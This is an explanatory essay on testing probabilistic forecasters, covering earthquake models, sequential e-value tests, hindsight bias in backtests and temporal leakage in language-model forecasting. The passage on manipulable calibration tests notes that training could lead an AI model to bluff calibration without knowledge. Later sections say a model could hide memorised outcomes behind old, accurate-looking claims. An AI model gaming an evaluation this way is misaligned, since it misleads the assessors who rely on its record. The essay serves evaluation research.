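A finding of no preference does not show that the forecasters are equally good, because a small enough experiment will nearly always end that way. A developer could therefore make a poor model appear to match a good one by testing it on too few events. Checking the width of the interval guards against this, since only a narrow interval around zero is good evidence that the two are nearly equal. Serafini and colleagues also recommend calculating, before anyone looks at the outcomes, whether the expected amount of data could tell the forecasts apart.

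Real forecasts differ from cell to cell, and the usual interval is then the mean difference plus or minus t × s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of the differences across cells, N is the number of cells and t is a constant close to 2. This interval assumes that the mean difference is roughly normally distributed, which becomes doubtful when there are few events or when cells are correlated. The interval for a map with thousands of cells and nine earthquakes may therefore be much less reliable than you would expect from the number of cells.

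### How many questions do AI forecasters need?

Researchers who test language models can use more frequent events, but the same calculation applies. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) calls forecasting "sample-hungry" because each question reveals only a yes or no, not the probability that a good forecaster should have given. Its example is telling a calibrated 70 per cent forecast from a miscalibrated 60 per cent one. By the calculation used above, reaching a likelihood ratio of 20 would take about 139 independent questions, even though the second forecast is always ten points too low. Good forecasters differ by less than that, and their errors go in both directions. According to *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*, FutureSearch's summary of its own work on the same project, distinguishing a good forecaster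 from a great one takes more than 1,000 hard questions.

One team used AI agents to write 1,499 questions about events in the last months of 2025 and tested several models of that period on them. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.149, better than the 0.155 of its smaller version, GPT-5 Mini. Their 95 per cent intervals overlapped heavily (0.141–0.157 and 0.146–0.163), but GPT-5 came out ahead in 99.1 per cent of 10,000 random resamples of the results. Both models had answered the same questions, so a surprising outcome tended to worsen both scores, and much of the luck cancelled out in the difference. An assessor should therefore put the interval around the difference, as Serafini and colleagues do, rather than compare two separate intervals.

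A smaller comparison was less conclusive. On 500 of the questions, breaking each question into parts before forecasting improved the Brier score of another model, Gemini 3 Pro, from 0.141 to 0.132. This method scored better in 94.4 per cent of resamples, just short of the usual standards for statistical significance. If the true improvement is 0.009, an experiment would need roughly 1,500 questions to have an 80 per cent chance of a significant result.

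Questions can also cluster around the same topic. The set included 121 questions on diplomacy over the war in Gaza and 61 on oversight of Iran's nuclear programme. Bosse and colleagues used a language model to check pairs of questions for similarity and found few near-duplicates. But differently worded questions can still depend on the same event, such as a ceasefire, and ordinary resampling treats them as independent.

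We can also learn little about rare disasters from these results. About 29 per cent of the questions resolved "yes", and Bosse and colleagues aimed to avoid extreme base rates. If 1,499 questions each asked about an event with a 0.1 per cent probability, an assessor would expect only one or two of the events to happen. Errors in the ground truth would also matter more. When an expert checked 100 of the automatic resolutions, one "yes" should have been "no". At that error rate, about ten disasters would be wrongly recorded for every real one.

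### Checking the results early

Most people who run a slow experiment check the scores each year and are tempted to stop when one forecaster is clearly ahead. Ordinary significance tests are designed for a single check, and each extra one raises the chance that a lucky lead will count as significant. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated 600 forecasts from two equally good forecasters. An ordinary test should have wrongly declared one of them better 5 per cent of the time, but it did so 12 per cent of the time when the assessor could also stop after 150, 300 or 450 forecasts. The rate reached 15 per cent in some simulations.

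Henzi and Ziegel instead use e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. You can think of it as the money a gambler has after betting one unit against the hypothesis at fair or unfavourable odds. A large e-value is therefore evidence against the hypothesis.

Suppose an established forecaster says 20 per cent on every question and a challenger says 40 per cent. Under the Brier score, the established forecaster is expected to do at least as well as the challenger if the true probability is at most 30 per cent, the midpoint of the two forecasts. A gambler who doubts that the established forecaster is at least as good starts with 1 unit and places a bet that multiplies the money by 4/3 if the event happens and by 6/7 if it does not. At a true probability of 30 per cent, the expected multiplier is 0.3 × 4/3 + 0.7 × 6/7 =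 1, so the bet is fair. At any lower probability, the gambler loses on average.

| Question | Did the event happen? | Multiplier | Money afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 4/3 | 1.33 |
| 2 | no | 6/7 | 1.14 |
| 3 | yes | 4/3 | 1.52 |
| 4 | yes | 4/3 | 2.03 |
| 5 | no | 6/7 | 1.74 |

If the established forecaster is at least as good, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If many gamblers each stopped on reaching 20, their average holding could not exceed 1, because none of the bets was favourable, so no more than a twentieth of them could hold 20. This limit holds however often they check their money and whenever they stop. The likelihood ratio in the earthquake example is also an e-value, against the hypothesis that the rival's probabilities are exactly right, so an assessor can check it every year.

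The gambler in the table needs more data because the hypothesis being tested is broader. It includes cases where the established forecaster is wrong but still the better of the two. If the true probability is 40 per cent and the money grows at its average rate, it reaches 20 after about 133 questions. A likelihood ratio between exactly 20 per cent and exactly 40 per cent would reach 20 after about 29.

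Henzi and Ziegel test the hypothesis that one forecaster is at least as good as the other every time, so rejecting it can tell us little. They compared two versions of a statistical rain forecast for Brussels airport, with average Brier scores of 0.117 and 0.118. An ordinary test of the average difference gave a p-value of 0.07, but the e-value was above 100. That e-value is strong evidence that the version with the worse average was not at least as good every day, but few people would have believed that it was.

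In *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, Choe and Ramdas (2021) give the example of a forecaster who is slightly better than a rival on Sundays and much worse on every other day. A test of whether the rival is at least as good every time would eventually count in this forecaster's favour. They therefore test which forecaster has been better on average so far. They also provide a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with say 95 per cent probability, all contain the true average difference. The method assumes that score differences have a known limit, but not that the world stays the same over time.

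They applied it to 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019, comparing probabilities from Las Vegas betting odds with those from the website FiveThirtyEight. After all the games, the interval for the Vegas odds' advantage in Brier score ran from about 0.0006 to 0.0027, and the e-value against the hypothesis that the Vegas odds were no better was 2,979. Their lead became clear only after about 10,000 games, or four seasons. Two competent forecasters can therefore take years to tell apart, even when several events resolve every day.

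Anytime-valid methods allow early looks at the results, but their intervals are wider than ordinary ones, and e-values detect a real difference less often than a test with a fixed sample size. Because the log score has no limit, Choe and Ramdas either cap it, which makes it slightly improper, or use a rescaled version. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, use e-values to test one forecaster's calibration, and *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) extends sequential comparison from pairs of models to larger groups.

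E-values help least when horizons are long. If each forecast resolves h periods after it was made, Henzi and Ziegel split the record into h separate strands, multiply the e-values within each strand and average the results. Thirty-year forecasts made annually in one place would form thirty strands, each with only two resolved forecasts after 90 years. An assessor who pools forecasts from several places can multiply the e-values if the places are independent. If the places may be linked, the safe method is to average the e-values, which loses most of the speed that pooling was meant to provide.

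### Passing a test without knowing anything

In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster tested alone can pass a calibration check over a long record without knowing anything about the subject, whatever happens. They imagined a game against an opponent who controls the weather and wants the forecaster to look miscalibrated. An opponent who can predict the forecast always wins, by making it rain whenever the forecast chance of rain is below 50 per cent and keeping it dry otherwise. The forecaster can prevent this by choosing its forecasts partly at random, so that the opponent has to set the weather without knowing the exact forecast.

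Their survey *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) gives a short proof that a forecaster can be calibrated without any knowledge of the weather. The forecaster may use only forecasts on a grid, such as multiples of 10 per cent. If the opponent had to announce a strategy in advance, the forecaster could work out the chance of rain each day and round it to the grid, which would keep the forecasts calibrated to within the rounding over a long run. The minimax theorem of game theory then implies that the forecaster has a single randomised strategy that works against every strategy the opponent might use, even unannounced. The proof requires the number of forecasts to be much larger than the cube of the number of grid steps, so far more than 1,000 for multiples of 10 per cent.

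Checking calibration on subsets of days can expose a forecaster who passes the overall check. Suppose that two dry days always alternate with two wet ones, and a forecaster says 50 per cent every day. The forecasts are calibrated over all days, and also over odd and even days separately. But it always rains after two dry days, so checking only the days that follow two dry ones would expose the forecaster. However, Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved that, in the long run, some randomised strategy simultaneously passes every such check that a computer program could carry out.

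Sandroni then proved a result that extends beyond calibration to any test that gives a verdict after a fixed number of forecasts. If the test would very probably pass a forecaster who knew the true probabilities, whatever they were, then some strategy that requires no knowledge of the subject passes with the same high probability on every possible sequence of outcomes. *Calibration and Expert Testing* (Olszewski, 2015) describes many such results, in which a bluffer needs to know only the test. Keeping the test secret does not help much. Foster and Vohra point out that a bluffer can treat a secret test as a random choice among known tests, and if each of those would very probably pass a forecaster who knew the true probabilities, so would the random choice.

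Setting a score threshold does not solve the problem raised by the theorem. An assessor who required a Brier score below 0.2 would fail a forecaster who correctly gave every toss of a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of heads, because that forecaster would score 0.25. The test would therefore violate the condition that knowledgeable forecasters pass whatever the true probabilities are. When a subject may be inherently unpredictable, a poor score can result from either the forecaster's ignorance or that unpredictability.

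*A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs a test that a knowledgeable expert is likely to pass and a bluffer cannot be sure of passing. Sandroni's theorem implies that such a test cannot be guaranteed to reach a verdict by a date fixed in advance, which makes it a poor tool for anyone who has to decide whether to rely on a forecaster.

These theorems describe what a determined bluffer could do in the worst case, and do not imply that ordinary forecasters with good records are bluffing. They matter more for AI systems, because training can produce strategies that nobody intended. A developer who rewarded a model only for calibration would reward bluffing as much as knowledge. When events are rare, even a simple bluff is enough, because a model that always predicts the base rate is calibrated.

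### Comparing rival forecasters

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, showed that the problem of bluffers passing tests largely disappears when an assessor compares two experts and one of them knows the true probabilities. Suppose that each day's chance of rain is either 10 or 90 per cent, with equal likelihood. An informed expert knows which it is, while a bluffer says 50 per cent every day and is perfectly calibrated, because it rains on half the days. Tested alone, the bluffer looks like an honest expert on an unpredictable climate. But the bluffer's log score is lower than the informed expert's by an average of 0.37 per day, so the likelihood ratio between them reaches 20 after about eight days. Checking the bluffer's calibration separately for each of the informed expert's forecasts would also work, because it rains on nine in ten of the days when the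 informed expert says 90 per cent and the bluffer says 50.

The bluffer can pass when tested alone because, without a better-informed forecaster for comparison, an uncertain choice between 10 and 90 per cent is equivalent to a steady 50 per cent. An informed rival removes that equivalence. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test compares the two experts using the likelihood ratio. Either the test identifies the informed expert, or the two experts' forecasts soon become close. In the second case, the assessor may be unable to tell who knows more, but following the bluffer would do little harm on the questions tested.

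The guarantee has conditions, and the most important is that one of the experts is informed. If both are bluffing, the test still produces a winner. Two language models trained on much the same text may also share a mistaken belief, which comparing them cannot reveal. The experts must submit their forecasts without seeing each other's, since a bluffer who copies will tie. The comparison still needs enough resolved events, so it does not reduce the 765 region-years needed in the earthquake example.

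When no informed rival is available, an assessor can demand more from the expert or use their own knowledge in the test. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) describes a test that requires the expert to name a date by which it will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. An expert who knows the process passes, and an uninformed one cannot manipulate the test. But this works only for theories whose unknown quantities can be learned from data, as in standard statistical models, and a one-off change such as a new technology may not fit any such theory.

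*Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009) gives the assessor prior beliefs about how the outcomes might arise. A likelihood test can then separate informed experts from uninformed ones with high probability under those beliefs. The assessor's own forecasts stand in for the missing rival, much as a reference model does in earthquake forecasting. The test rejects even an informed expert if the assessor quickly learns the true probabilities from the data, because the expert then has little to add.

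## Why can a good record on past events mislead?

Finding out which of two earthquake models forecasts better can take decades, so developers usually start by testing them on past earthquakes, which takes hours. They also use the same records to set the models' parameters. A common version of the ETAS model has nine parameters, and seismologists choose the values that make a past catalogue of earthquakes most probable.

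Retrospective tests also expose broken models, because a model that cannot describe the earthquakes it was fitted to is unlikely to describe new ones. Passing such a test is much weaker evidence than failing one. In *Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California*, Bayona, Savran and colleagues (2022) regard good retrospective results as a useful sanity check but an unreliable guide to performance on new data.

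A model fitted to a past record captures some of the record's accidents along with its regularities. In the simplest case, compared with using the parameters' true values, fitting raises the total log score by about half a point per parameter on the old data and lowers it by about half a point per parameter on new data. Statisticians therefore often subtract one point per parameter from each model's score on the old data before comparing models, a correction called the Akaike information criterion.

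This correction covers only the parameters that developers count. Before publishing, they may also have tried several regions, magnitude thresholds and combinations of data. If 16 candidate models are all as good as the reference model, each has a 2.5 per cent chance of looking significantly better by luck. If their results are also independent, there is a 33 per cent chance that at least one will look significantly better, and the best-scoring one will on average appear about 1.8 standard errors better than it is.

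### Sixteen hybrid models in California

Seismologists in California tested 16 models on past earthquakes and then on later ones. The models came out of a five-year experiment that began in 2006, in which competing models forecast the number of earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more in each of about 7,700 cells. The most successful was HKJ, named after Helmstetter, Kagan and Jackson. It spreads the location of each small earthquake since 1981 over the surrounding area and assumes that larger earthquakes will strike where small ones have been common.

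In 2014, Rhoades and colleagues tried to improve HKJ by combining it with its rivals. A typical hybrid calculates the rate in each cell as:

λ(hybrid) = λ(HKJ) × exp(a + b[ln(1 + λ(partner))]^c)

The hybrid therefore raises HKJ's rate where the partner model predicts many earthquakes and lowers it where the partner predicts few. Rhoades and colleagues chose a, b and c to fit the earthquakes of 2006–2010, 31 in the whole region and 22 in southern California. They compared the hybrids with HKJ by information gain per earthquake. A model with twice HKJ's rate in every cell where an earthquake struck, without predicting more earthquakes overall, would have a gain of ln 2, or about 0.69. They subtracted a penalty for the three fitted parameters, about 0.1 per earthquake for the whole region.

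Bayona and his co-authors then scored the hybrids on the 40 earthquakes of 2011–2020, which had played no part in the fitting. The table shows the information gain over HKJ for three of the hybrids and for their partner models alone. BIRD uses plate motions and geology, PI uses the locations of strong fluctuations in earthquake activity, and SHEN uses measurements of ground deformation in southern California.

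| Partner model | Hybrid, 2006–2010 (in hindsight) | Hybrid, 2011–2020 | Partner alone, 2006–2010 | Partner alone, 2011–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | +0.25 | −0.42 | −0.70 | −1.62 |
| PI | +0.25 | −0.71 | −0.31 | −3.38 |
| SHEN | +0.5 | −0.68 | −0.53 | −0.29 |

The SHEN hybrid did significantly better than HKJ on past earthquakes, but none of the 16 hybrids did so over the next ten years. The scores of the three hybrids in the table fell by between 0.67 and 1.2 per earthquake from their earlier results, several times more than the penalty for fitting had allowed for.

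Bayona and colleagues think that the fit was unstable because it relied on so few earthquakes, and that other years would have produced different parameters. Multiplying the models' rates then made the errors worse. Where a partner model's rate was low, the hybrid lowered HKJ's rate further, and many of the new earthquakes struck in cells where most models had forecast low rates. On their own, BIRD and PI also did worse relative to HKJ than before. SHEN did better, but its hybrid still went from the largest gain to a large loss, which suggests that the problem lay in how the models were combined.

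The ten years of new data have weaknesses too. No large earthquake struck California's major known faults, which favoured HKJ over models that use fault and strain data. At least ten of the 40 earthquakes came from two clusters. The results therefore do not show that strain data are useless for forecasting. GEAR1, a global hybrid of strain data and past earthquakes, was still outperforming its components after 651 new earthquakes. Its makers had fitted it to 1,085 earthquakes, about 35 times as many as the Californian hybrids were fitted to.

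### Shuffled months and a missing earthquake

A developer can keep some past data out of training and use it only for testing. This works well for photographs of cats, where one picture gives little information about the next. It can fail for earthquakes because they trigger one another, so a burst of aftershocks in the training data can reveal a large earthquake in the test data.

In 2021, Chen, Amos and Nickel published a benchmark for neural point processes, which are neural networks that forecast when and where events will occur. It contained earthquakes in and around Japan from 1990 to 2020, divided into month-long segments. The segments alternated between training and testing, so a model could train on the aftershocks that followed a test month. They also left out November 2010 to December 2011 because they considered the sequences in those months too long and "outliers". Those months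 included the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake of 2011, the largest ever recorded in Japan.

In *EarthquakeNPP*, Stockman, Lawson and Werner (2024) put the Japanese data back in date order, restored the missing months and retested three neural models. The table shows the models' information gain over a model in which earthquakes occur independently at a constant rate.

| Version of the data | NSTPP | DeepSTPP | AutoSTPP |
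|---|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark | 11.26 | 11.77 | 12.16 |
| Date order, with Tohoku | 1.99 | 2.95 | 2.76 |

The models lost between 75 and 82 per cent of their apparent gain, and DeepSTPP replaced AutoSTPP in first place. The comparison does not show how much of this change came from shuffling the months and how much from omitting Tohoku. Missing data may also have contributed, because the catalogue contains only earthquakes above magnitude 4 from 2009 onwards, and all the new test years fall after that change. Stockman and colleagues therefore advise against using even the corrected Japanese data in future benchmarks.

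Later papers that adopted the Japanese benchmark did not compare their models with ETAS either. Stockman and colleagues made that comparison on several Californian catalogues, always training on earlier years and testing on later ones. For the whole of California, they trained on about 79,000 earthquakes and tested on 23,000 from 2007 to early 2020. None of the five neural models beat ETAS overall. Some matched it or did slightly better at forecasting when earthquakes would occur, but ETAS was always better at forecasting where.

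Two of the neural models could simulate whole days of earthquakes quickly enough for CSEP's consistency tests, which check whether observations fall within the forecast range. Each model simulated every test day 10,000 times. A perfectly calibrated model should pass on about 95 per cent of days. For all of California, ETAS passed the earthquake-number test on 95.8 per cent of days and the location test on 92.0 per cent. SMASH, a neural model, passed them on 86.2 and 68.6 per cent of days, and DSTPP, the other neural model, on 86.7 and 88.6 per cent. In southern California, DSTPP passed the same two tests on 27.4 and 6.1 per cent of days.

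The neural models fell furthest behind after large earthquakes, such as the magnitude 7.2 El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake of 2010. ETAS assumes that larger earthquakes trigger more aftershocks over a wider area, but none of the neural models took magnitudes into account in this way. Some also considered only the last 20 earthquakes, which is very few in the middle of an aftershock sequence. The neural models did relatively well during quiet periods because they could follow gradual changes in the background rate, which ETAS assumes is constant. In a swarm, a cluster without one dominant earthquake, DeepSTPP forecast the timing better than ETAS did.

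These results are evidence against only five designs and don't settle what neural networks in general can do. Two earlier neural models that forecast only when earthquakes occur had moderately outperformed a timing-only version of ETAS. But the original benchmark had omitted the kind of sequence on which the five models were weakest, so nobody could have discovered this weakness from it.

### Replaying the past one period at a time

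Keeping the data in date order is the first step towards a pseudo-prospective test. *Design and Implementation of a 25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China* replayed the 288 months from January 2000 to December 2023 in Sichuan and Yunnan. For each month, the researchers refitted two versions of ETAS to the earlier earthquakes and simulated the month 100,000 times. One version assumed a uniform background rate, while the other let it vary by location. They compared the two at five magnitude thresholds and on six maps, with cells ranging from about 195 square kilometres to the whole region.

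The version with a varying background rate did better when data were plentiful, such as when the test included all earthquakes above magnitude 3. At higher magnitude thresholds and on finer maps, random fluctuations often hid any difference.

In some cells hit by the aftershocks of great earthquakes, more earthquakes occurred than in any of the 100,000 simulations. A simple count of the simulations would give such an outcome a probability of zero and the model an infinitely bad log score. An assessor can extend the simulated distribution with a power law, assign a fixed minimum probability or leave the cell out, and the choice affects which model ranks higher. The researchers recommend the power law, which agrees with the theory behind ETAS, but they chose it after comparing all three methods on outcomes they already had. Leaving the cells out would remove the events that matter most, the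 same mistake the Japanese benchmark made.

Withholding later data from a model does not remove its designer's knowledge of what happened, as the magnitude 8.0 Wenchuan earthquake of 2008 illustrates. ETAS does not represent the slow build-up of stress on individual faults, so its simulations may almost never produce a great earthquake on a fault that has none in the earlier record. A seismologist could add that process to the model today and rerun the test using only data from before 2008, but would already know which fault had ruptured, and that knowledge could influence the design. Since June 2024, the same team has also issued forecasts of future earthquakes, which avoids the problem.

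*A decade-long pseudo-prospective evaluation of UCERF3-ETAS next-day seismicity forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2026) reports a second pseudo-prospective test, this one in California. UCERF3-ETAS combines ETAS with a long-term model of how faults rupture and recover. The researchers produced a forecast for each day from August 2008 to August 2018, again with 100,000 simulations, and compared the forecasts with 17,655 earthquakes of magnitude 2.5 or more. The predicted numbers of earthquakes generally agreed with the observed numbers, even during the El Mayor–Cucapah sequence, but less well during swarms.

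They also compared UCERF3-ETAS with 27 older models whose daily forecasts CSEP had collected in advance. UCERF3-ETAS had a positive information gain in most periods. But its developers published it in 2017, when most of those ten years had already passed, so part of the gain may reflect what seismologists learned during the test period. A replay can also use better data than a live forecaster would have had. Stockman and colleagues explain that automatic systems first produce preliminary locations, which seismologists review later, and that networks miss many small earthquakes just after a large one.

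### A 2026 search for warning signs

Hindsight is hardest to control in the search for precursors, the changes that may occur before a large earthquake. In 2026, Karimpouli, Martínez-Garzón and colleagues, in *Preparatory phase of large earthquakes illuminated by unsupervised categorization*, applied machine learning to the months and years before five large earthquakes. They grouped small earthquakes close together in time, space and magnitude into "families", and described each family by about 100 features, such as how tightly its members clustered. The K-means algorithm then sorted the families into categories without data on which ones had come shortly before a large earthquake.

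The researchers found a distinct category, which they call "critical", in the weeks or months before three of the five main earthquakes (L'Aquila, Italy, 2009; Iquique, Chile, 2014; and Kahramanmaraş, Türkiye, 2023). They found no such category before the other two (Amatrice, Italy, 2016; and Noto, Japan, 2024).

The researchers knew the outcomes, even though the algorithm was given no labels. They chose the three successful cases because earlier studies had already found unusual activity before those earthquakes. They defined "critical" families as those that, in hindsight, occurred close to failure. They also tried five sorting algorithms on the Kahramanmaraş data and chose K-means partly because its categories fitted the known history of the region. These choices are reasonable in exploratory research, but each makes it easier to find a pattern in these particular earthquakes.

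All five cases also come from places where a large earthquake struck, so they cannot show how often the pattern would give a false alarm elsewhere. Suppose the pattern appeared before 60 per cent of large earthquakes and in only 1 per cent of other months. In a region with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a large earthquake each month, only about 6 per cent of alarms would be followed by one. A forecaster could still use such a signal to raise a probability, but only after someone had measured how often the pattern appears in many regions without large earthquakes.

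GFZ's *Hidden seismicity patterns before large earthquakes uncovered*, a news release from the German research centre that led the study, says the team also tested the method "prospectively". In that test, the team updated the analysis as each new earthquake arrived, but used the same past sequences. By the definitions used here, the test was pseudo-prospective at best. Karimpouli stresses in the release that the method does not allow deterministic prediction, and describes it as a way to recognise when a fault system is behaving unusually.

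### Forecasters that may have read the answer

The researchers in China could refit ETAS every month because it has only a handful of parameters. Retraining a large language model for every forecast date would be too expensive, so developers use backtesting, in which they ask an existing model to forecast events with known outcomes as if from an earlier date. This is meant to be a pseudo-prospective test, but information from after the forecast date can reach the model in several ways. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) collects examples of this temporal leakage.

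The most obvious way for a model to have information about a past event's outcome is through its training data. Developers usually publish a cutoff date after which a model should have little information, and assessors test it on later events. But developers publish these dates to warn users about outdated answers, and don't guarantee that the training data contains no later text. Some cutoffs cover only the main stage of training, and people's ratings of the model's answers, collected later, can add newer information. A version of GPT-4o released in August 2024 had a stated cutoff of October 2023, but when a prompt gave the cutoff as November 2023, the model correctly gave 15 November as the date of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi. Paleka and his co-authors acknowledge that this could have been a guess, because newspapers were already discussing a possible visit by October.

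An assessor can avoid most of this problem by using only questions that resolve after the model's release. Even then, the developer's standing instructions to the model may contain facts from after its cutoff. The instructions for one version of Claude, which had a cutoff of November 2024, reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025.

Search engines can leak information too. A web page may keep its original date after someone updates it, or display recent headlines beside an old article. When Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese organisation Nihon Hidankyo and allowed only results from January to September 2024, they found a page dated 14 January that mentioned its Nobel Peace Prize, which was announced in October. Leakage can occur even if every page contains only old text, because a modern search engine ranks pages using what has become important since. A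 search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently displayed results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Removing every article that reveals the outcome can create a new bias. An article may have pointed towards the wrong answer before its publisher updated it. Someone forecasting at the time would have read the misleading version, but the model in the backtest sees neither version, so its task is easier. Paleka and colleagues suggest keeping archived copies of reliable pages from each period and searching them with older or simpler software, although this will probably find less useful material.

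The choice of questions can also reveal answers. Suppose someone in 2021 asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. An assessor in 2025 might include the question because her death had settled it. A model could then work out the answer from the test date and her birth date, without any information about her health. She would not have turned 100 until 2026, so a question resolved by 2025 could only have resolved as "no". Long-horizon questions are especially prone to this problem. Thirty-year earthquake forecasts, for example, can resolve early only as "yes".

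Paleka and colleagues found that the answer could be inferred in this way for at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10 per cent in another. Evaluators can avoid this by including a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. For thirty-year forecasts, this means using only questions that are at least thirty years old.

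Writing questions from old news articles introduces a different bias, because newspapers report what happened far more often than what did not. One dataset included a question about whether a body would turn up in a bin on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand, so the question is itself a clue to the answer. The dataset also included altered versions of its questions with the opposite answer, but simple classifiers could still use such clues to answer more than 80 per cent of the yes-or-no questions correctly.

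### Measuring how much leakage helped

A model can do better on earlier questions without having memorised any of the answers. This can badly mislead the many assessors who suspect leakage when a model scores much better on questions that resolved before its cutoff than on those that resolved after it. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested five leading models using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so that no answer could have been in the training data. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions than on the later half, which an assessor would normally interpret as leakage. The largest difference in Brier score, measured relative to human forecasters, was 0.061.

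The cause was probably recency. A model knows more about the world just after its cutoff than a year later, so its forecasts get worse over time. Memorised answers produce the same pattern. Zhang and Stadie proved that no one can separate the two effects using only forecasts and outcomes, however many questions there are. If a model has an average Brier score of 0.10 on questions from before its cutoff, its score without leakage could have been anything from 0.10 to 1. Narrowing this range requires information from outside the backtest.

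Comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff can reveal leakage. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually with time, but a model cannot memorise outcomes from after its cutoff. If its scores suddenly worsen at that date, this indicates leakage. The method needs a fairly accurate cutoff date and measures leakage only near it. It can also underestimate leakage, because the training data may contain little text about the last few weeks before the cutoff.

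Another method estimates leakage using a second model whose training ended before any of the test questions resolved. For example, the audited model's average Brier score might worsen from 0.12 on questions that resolved before its cutoff to 0.18 on those that resolved after it, while the second model's score on the same two groups worsens from 0.17 to 0.19. The second model could not have memorised any answers, so its change of 0.02 reflects recency and differences between the questions. The remaining 0.04 of the audited model's change is the estimate of leakage, and adding it to the model's score before the cutoff gives an adjusted score of 0.16. This assumes that time affects both models equally. If the second model is too weak to benefit from recent knowledge, the method will overestimate leakage.

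A model doesn't need to remember an answer perfectly to benefit. Zhang and Stadie describe leakage as pulling a forecast part of the way towards the outcome:

forecast = (1 − w) × legitimate forecast + w × outcome

The Brier score is then multiplied by (1 − w)². If the event happens, a forecast of 40 per cent made without leakage scores 0.36. With w = 0.5, leakage raises the forecast to 70 per cent and lowers the score to 0.09, so half of the possible leakage produces three quarters of the possible improvement.

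The formula also implies that leakage helps most when an outcome was surprising and the training data covered it well. Disasters often meet both conditions, since few people expect them and newspapers report on them for months. So a backtest could exaggerate a model's skill most on the rare events for which assessors have the least other evidence.

To check their methods, Zhang and Stadie trained pairs of similar models and deliberately leaked answers to one model in each pair. The methods detected the leakage, tracked how much there was and found none in the clean models. When Zhang and Stadie tested leading commercial models, they found one clear sign of leakage at a cutoff. They found no significant leakage at the cutoffs tested in five other models, although the simple before-and-after comparison would have made those models look suspicious. The tests could have missed small amounts,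 but the results suggest that many backtests may be usable if assessors adjust them properly.

### Keeping later information out

Preventing leakage would be better than correcting for it afterwards. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) presents TimeSPEC, a system that checks a model's reasoning before accepting its forecast. The model searches for pages from before the forecast date and explains its prediction. A supervisor then breaks the explanation into claims and looks up when each one first became public. If any claim is too recent, the system searches again for older evidence. The final forecast may use only the question and the claims that passed.

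The researchers measured leakage similarly, by estimating how much each claim in an explanation had influenced the forecast and calculating the share of that influence that came from claims too recent to be legitimate. The table shows this share for 1,942 questions that resolved before the models' cutoffs. The figures in brackets are accuracy, which is 100 per cent minus the Brier score as a percentage.

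| Model | Told to ignore later events | With date-limited search | With TimeSPEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 5.2% (80.5%) | 13.1% (85.4%) | 1.8% (83.9%) |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.7% (86.8%) | 8.9% (87.8%) | 1.0% (87.4%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.0% (83.9%) | 4.7% (84.2%) | 0.8% (83.9%) |

Searching with a date limit made the forecasts more accurate but multiplied the leakage. TimeSPEC removed more than four fifths of that leakage, though it also lowered accuracy. Claude lost all of the 0.3 points it had gained from searching, and Qwen lost 1.5 of its 4.9. Part of the lost accuracy probably came from leaked information, although the supervisor may also have rejected some legitimate evidence.

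On 827 questions that resolved after all the models' cutoffs, date-limited search still produced leakage of 17 to 19 per cent. The models could not have memorised those outcomes, so the later information must have come from the search results. TimeSPEC reduced leakage to between 3 and 4 per cent.

Both the measure and the remedy depend on what the model writes. A model that remembers an outcome could justify predicting it with old, accurate claims, and the measure would detect no leakage. TimeSPEC gives the model only approved claims for its final forecast, but what the model memorised in training may still affect the probability it chooses.

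Training a new model only on text written before a fixed date would remove this hidden source. Zhang and colleagues cite attempts by Drinkall and colleagues (2024) and He and colleagues (2025). Such a model could not have memorised later outcomes if its training texts were dated correctly, though a fair test would still need clean search results and fairly chosen questions. However, the model's knowledge would end before the first test question. Zhang and Stadie argue that such a model would be too outdated to stand in for the one an assessor wants to evaluate, so they use existing older models for comparison instead.

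This problem gets worse as the forecast horizon lengthens. To backtest thirty-year forecasts that resolved by 2026, developers would need a model trained only on text from 1996 or earlier. Far less digital text survives from that period, so the model would probably be much weaker than current ones, and its record would be weak evidence of how well current models can forecast 2056.

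## How does an earthquake forecast testing centre work?

Prospective tests avoid both hindsight and temporal leakage, and seismologists have run them at dedicated testing centres since 2007. They built the centres because decades of argument over earthquake prediction had settled very little. *The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability* (Schorlemmer, Werner and colleagues, 2018) describes a history of controversy and biased inference, with many disputes that peer review could not resolve. Researchers preferred different regions, periods, magnitude scales and data, so two groups could each report success and nobody could tell which had done better.

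In the early 2000s, the Southern California Earthquake Center (SCEC) and the USGS started the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM) project. According to *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* (2013), RELM encouraged participants to submit differing models, in the hope that competition would be more useful than a single consensus model. The group agreed on a common test, and its members submitted 19 forecasts for California covering the five years from January 2006. Rhoades and colleagues later built their hybrids from these forecasts.

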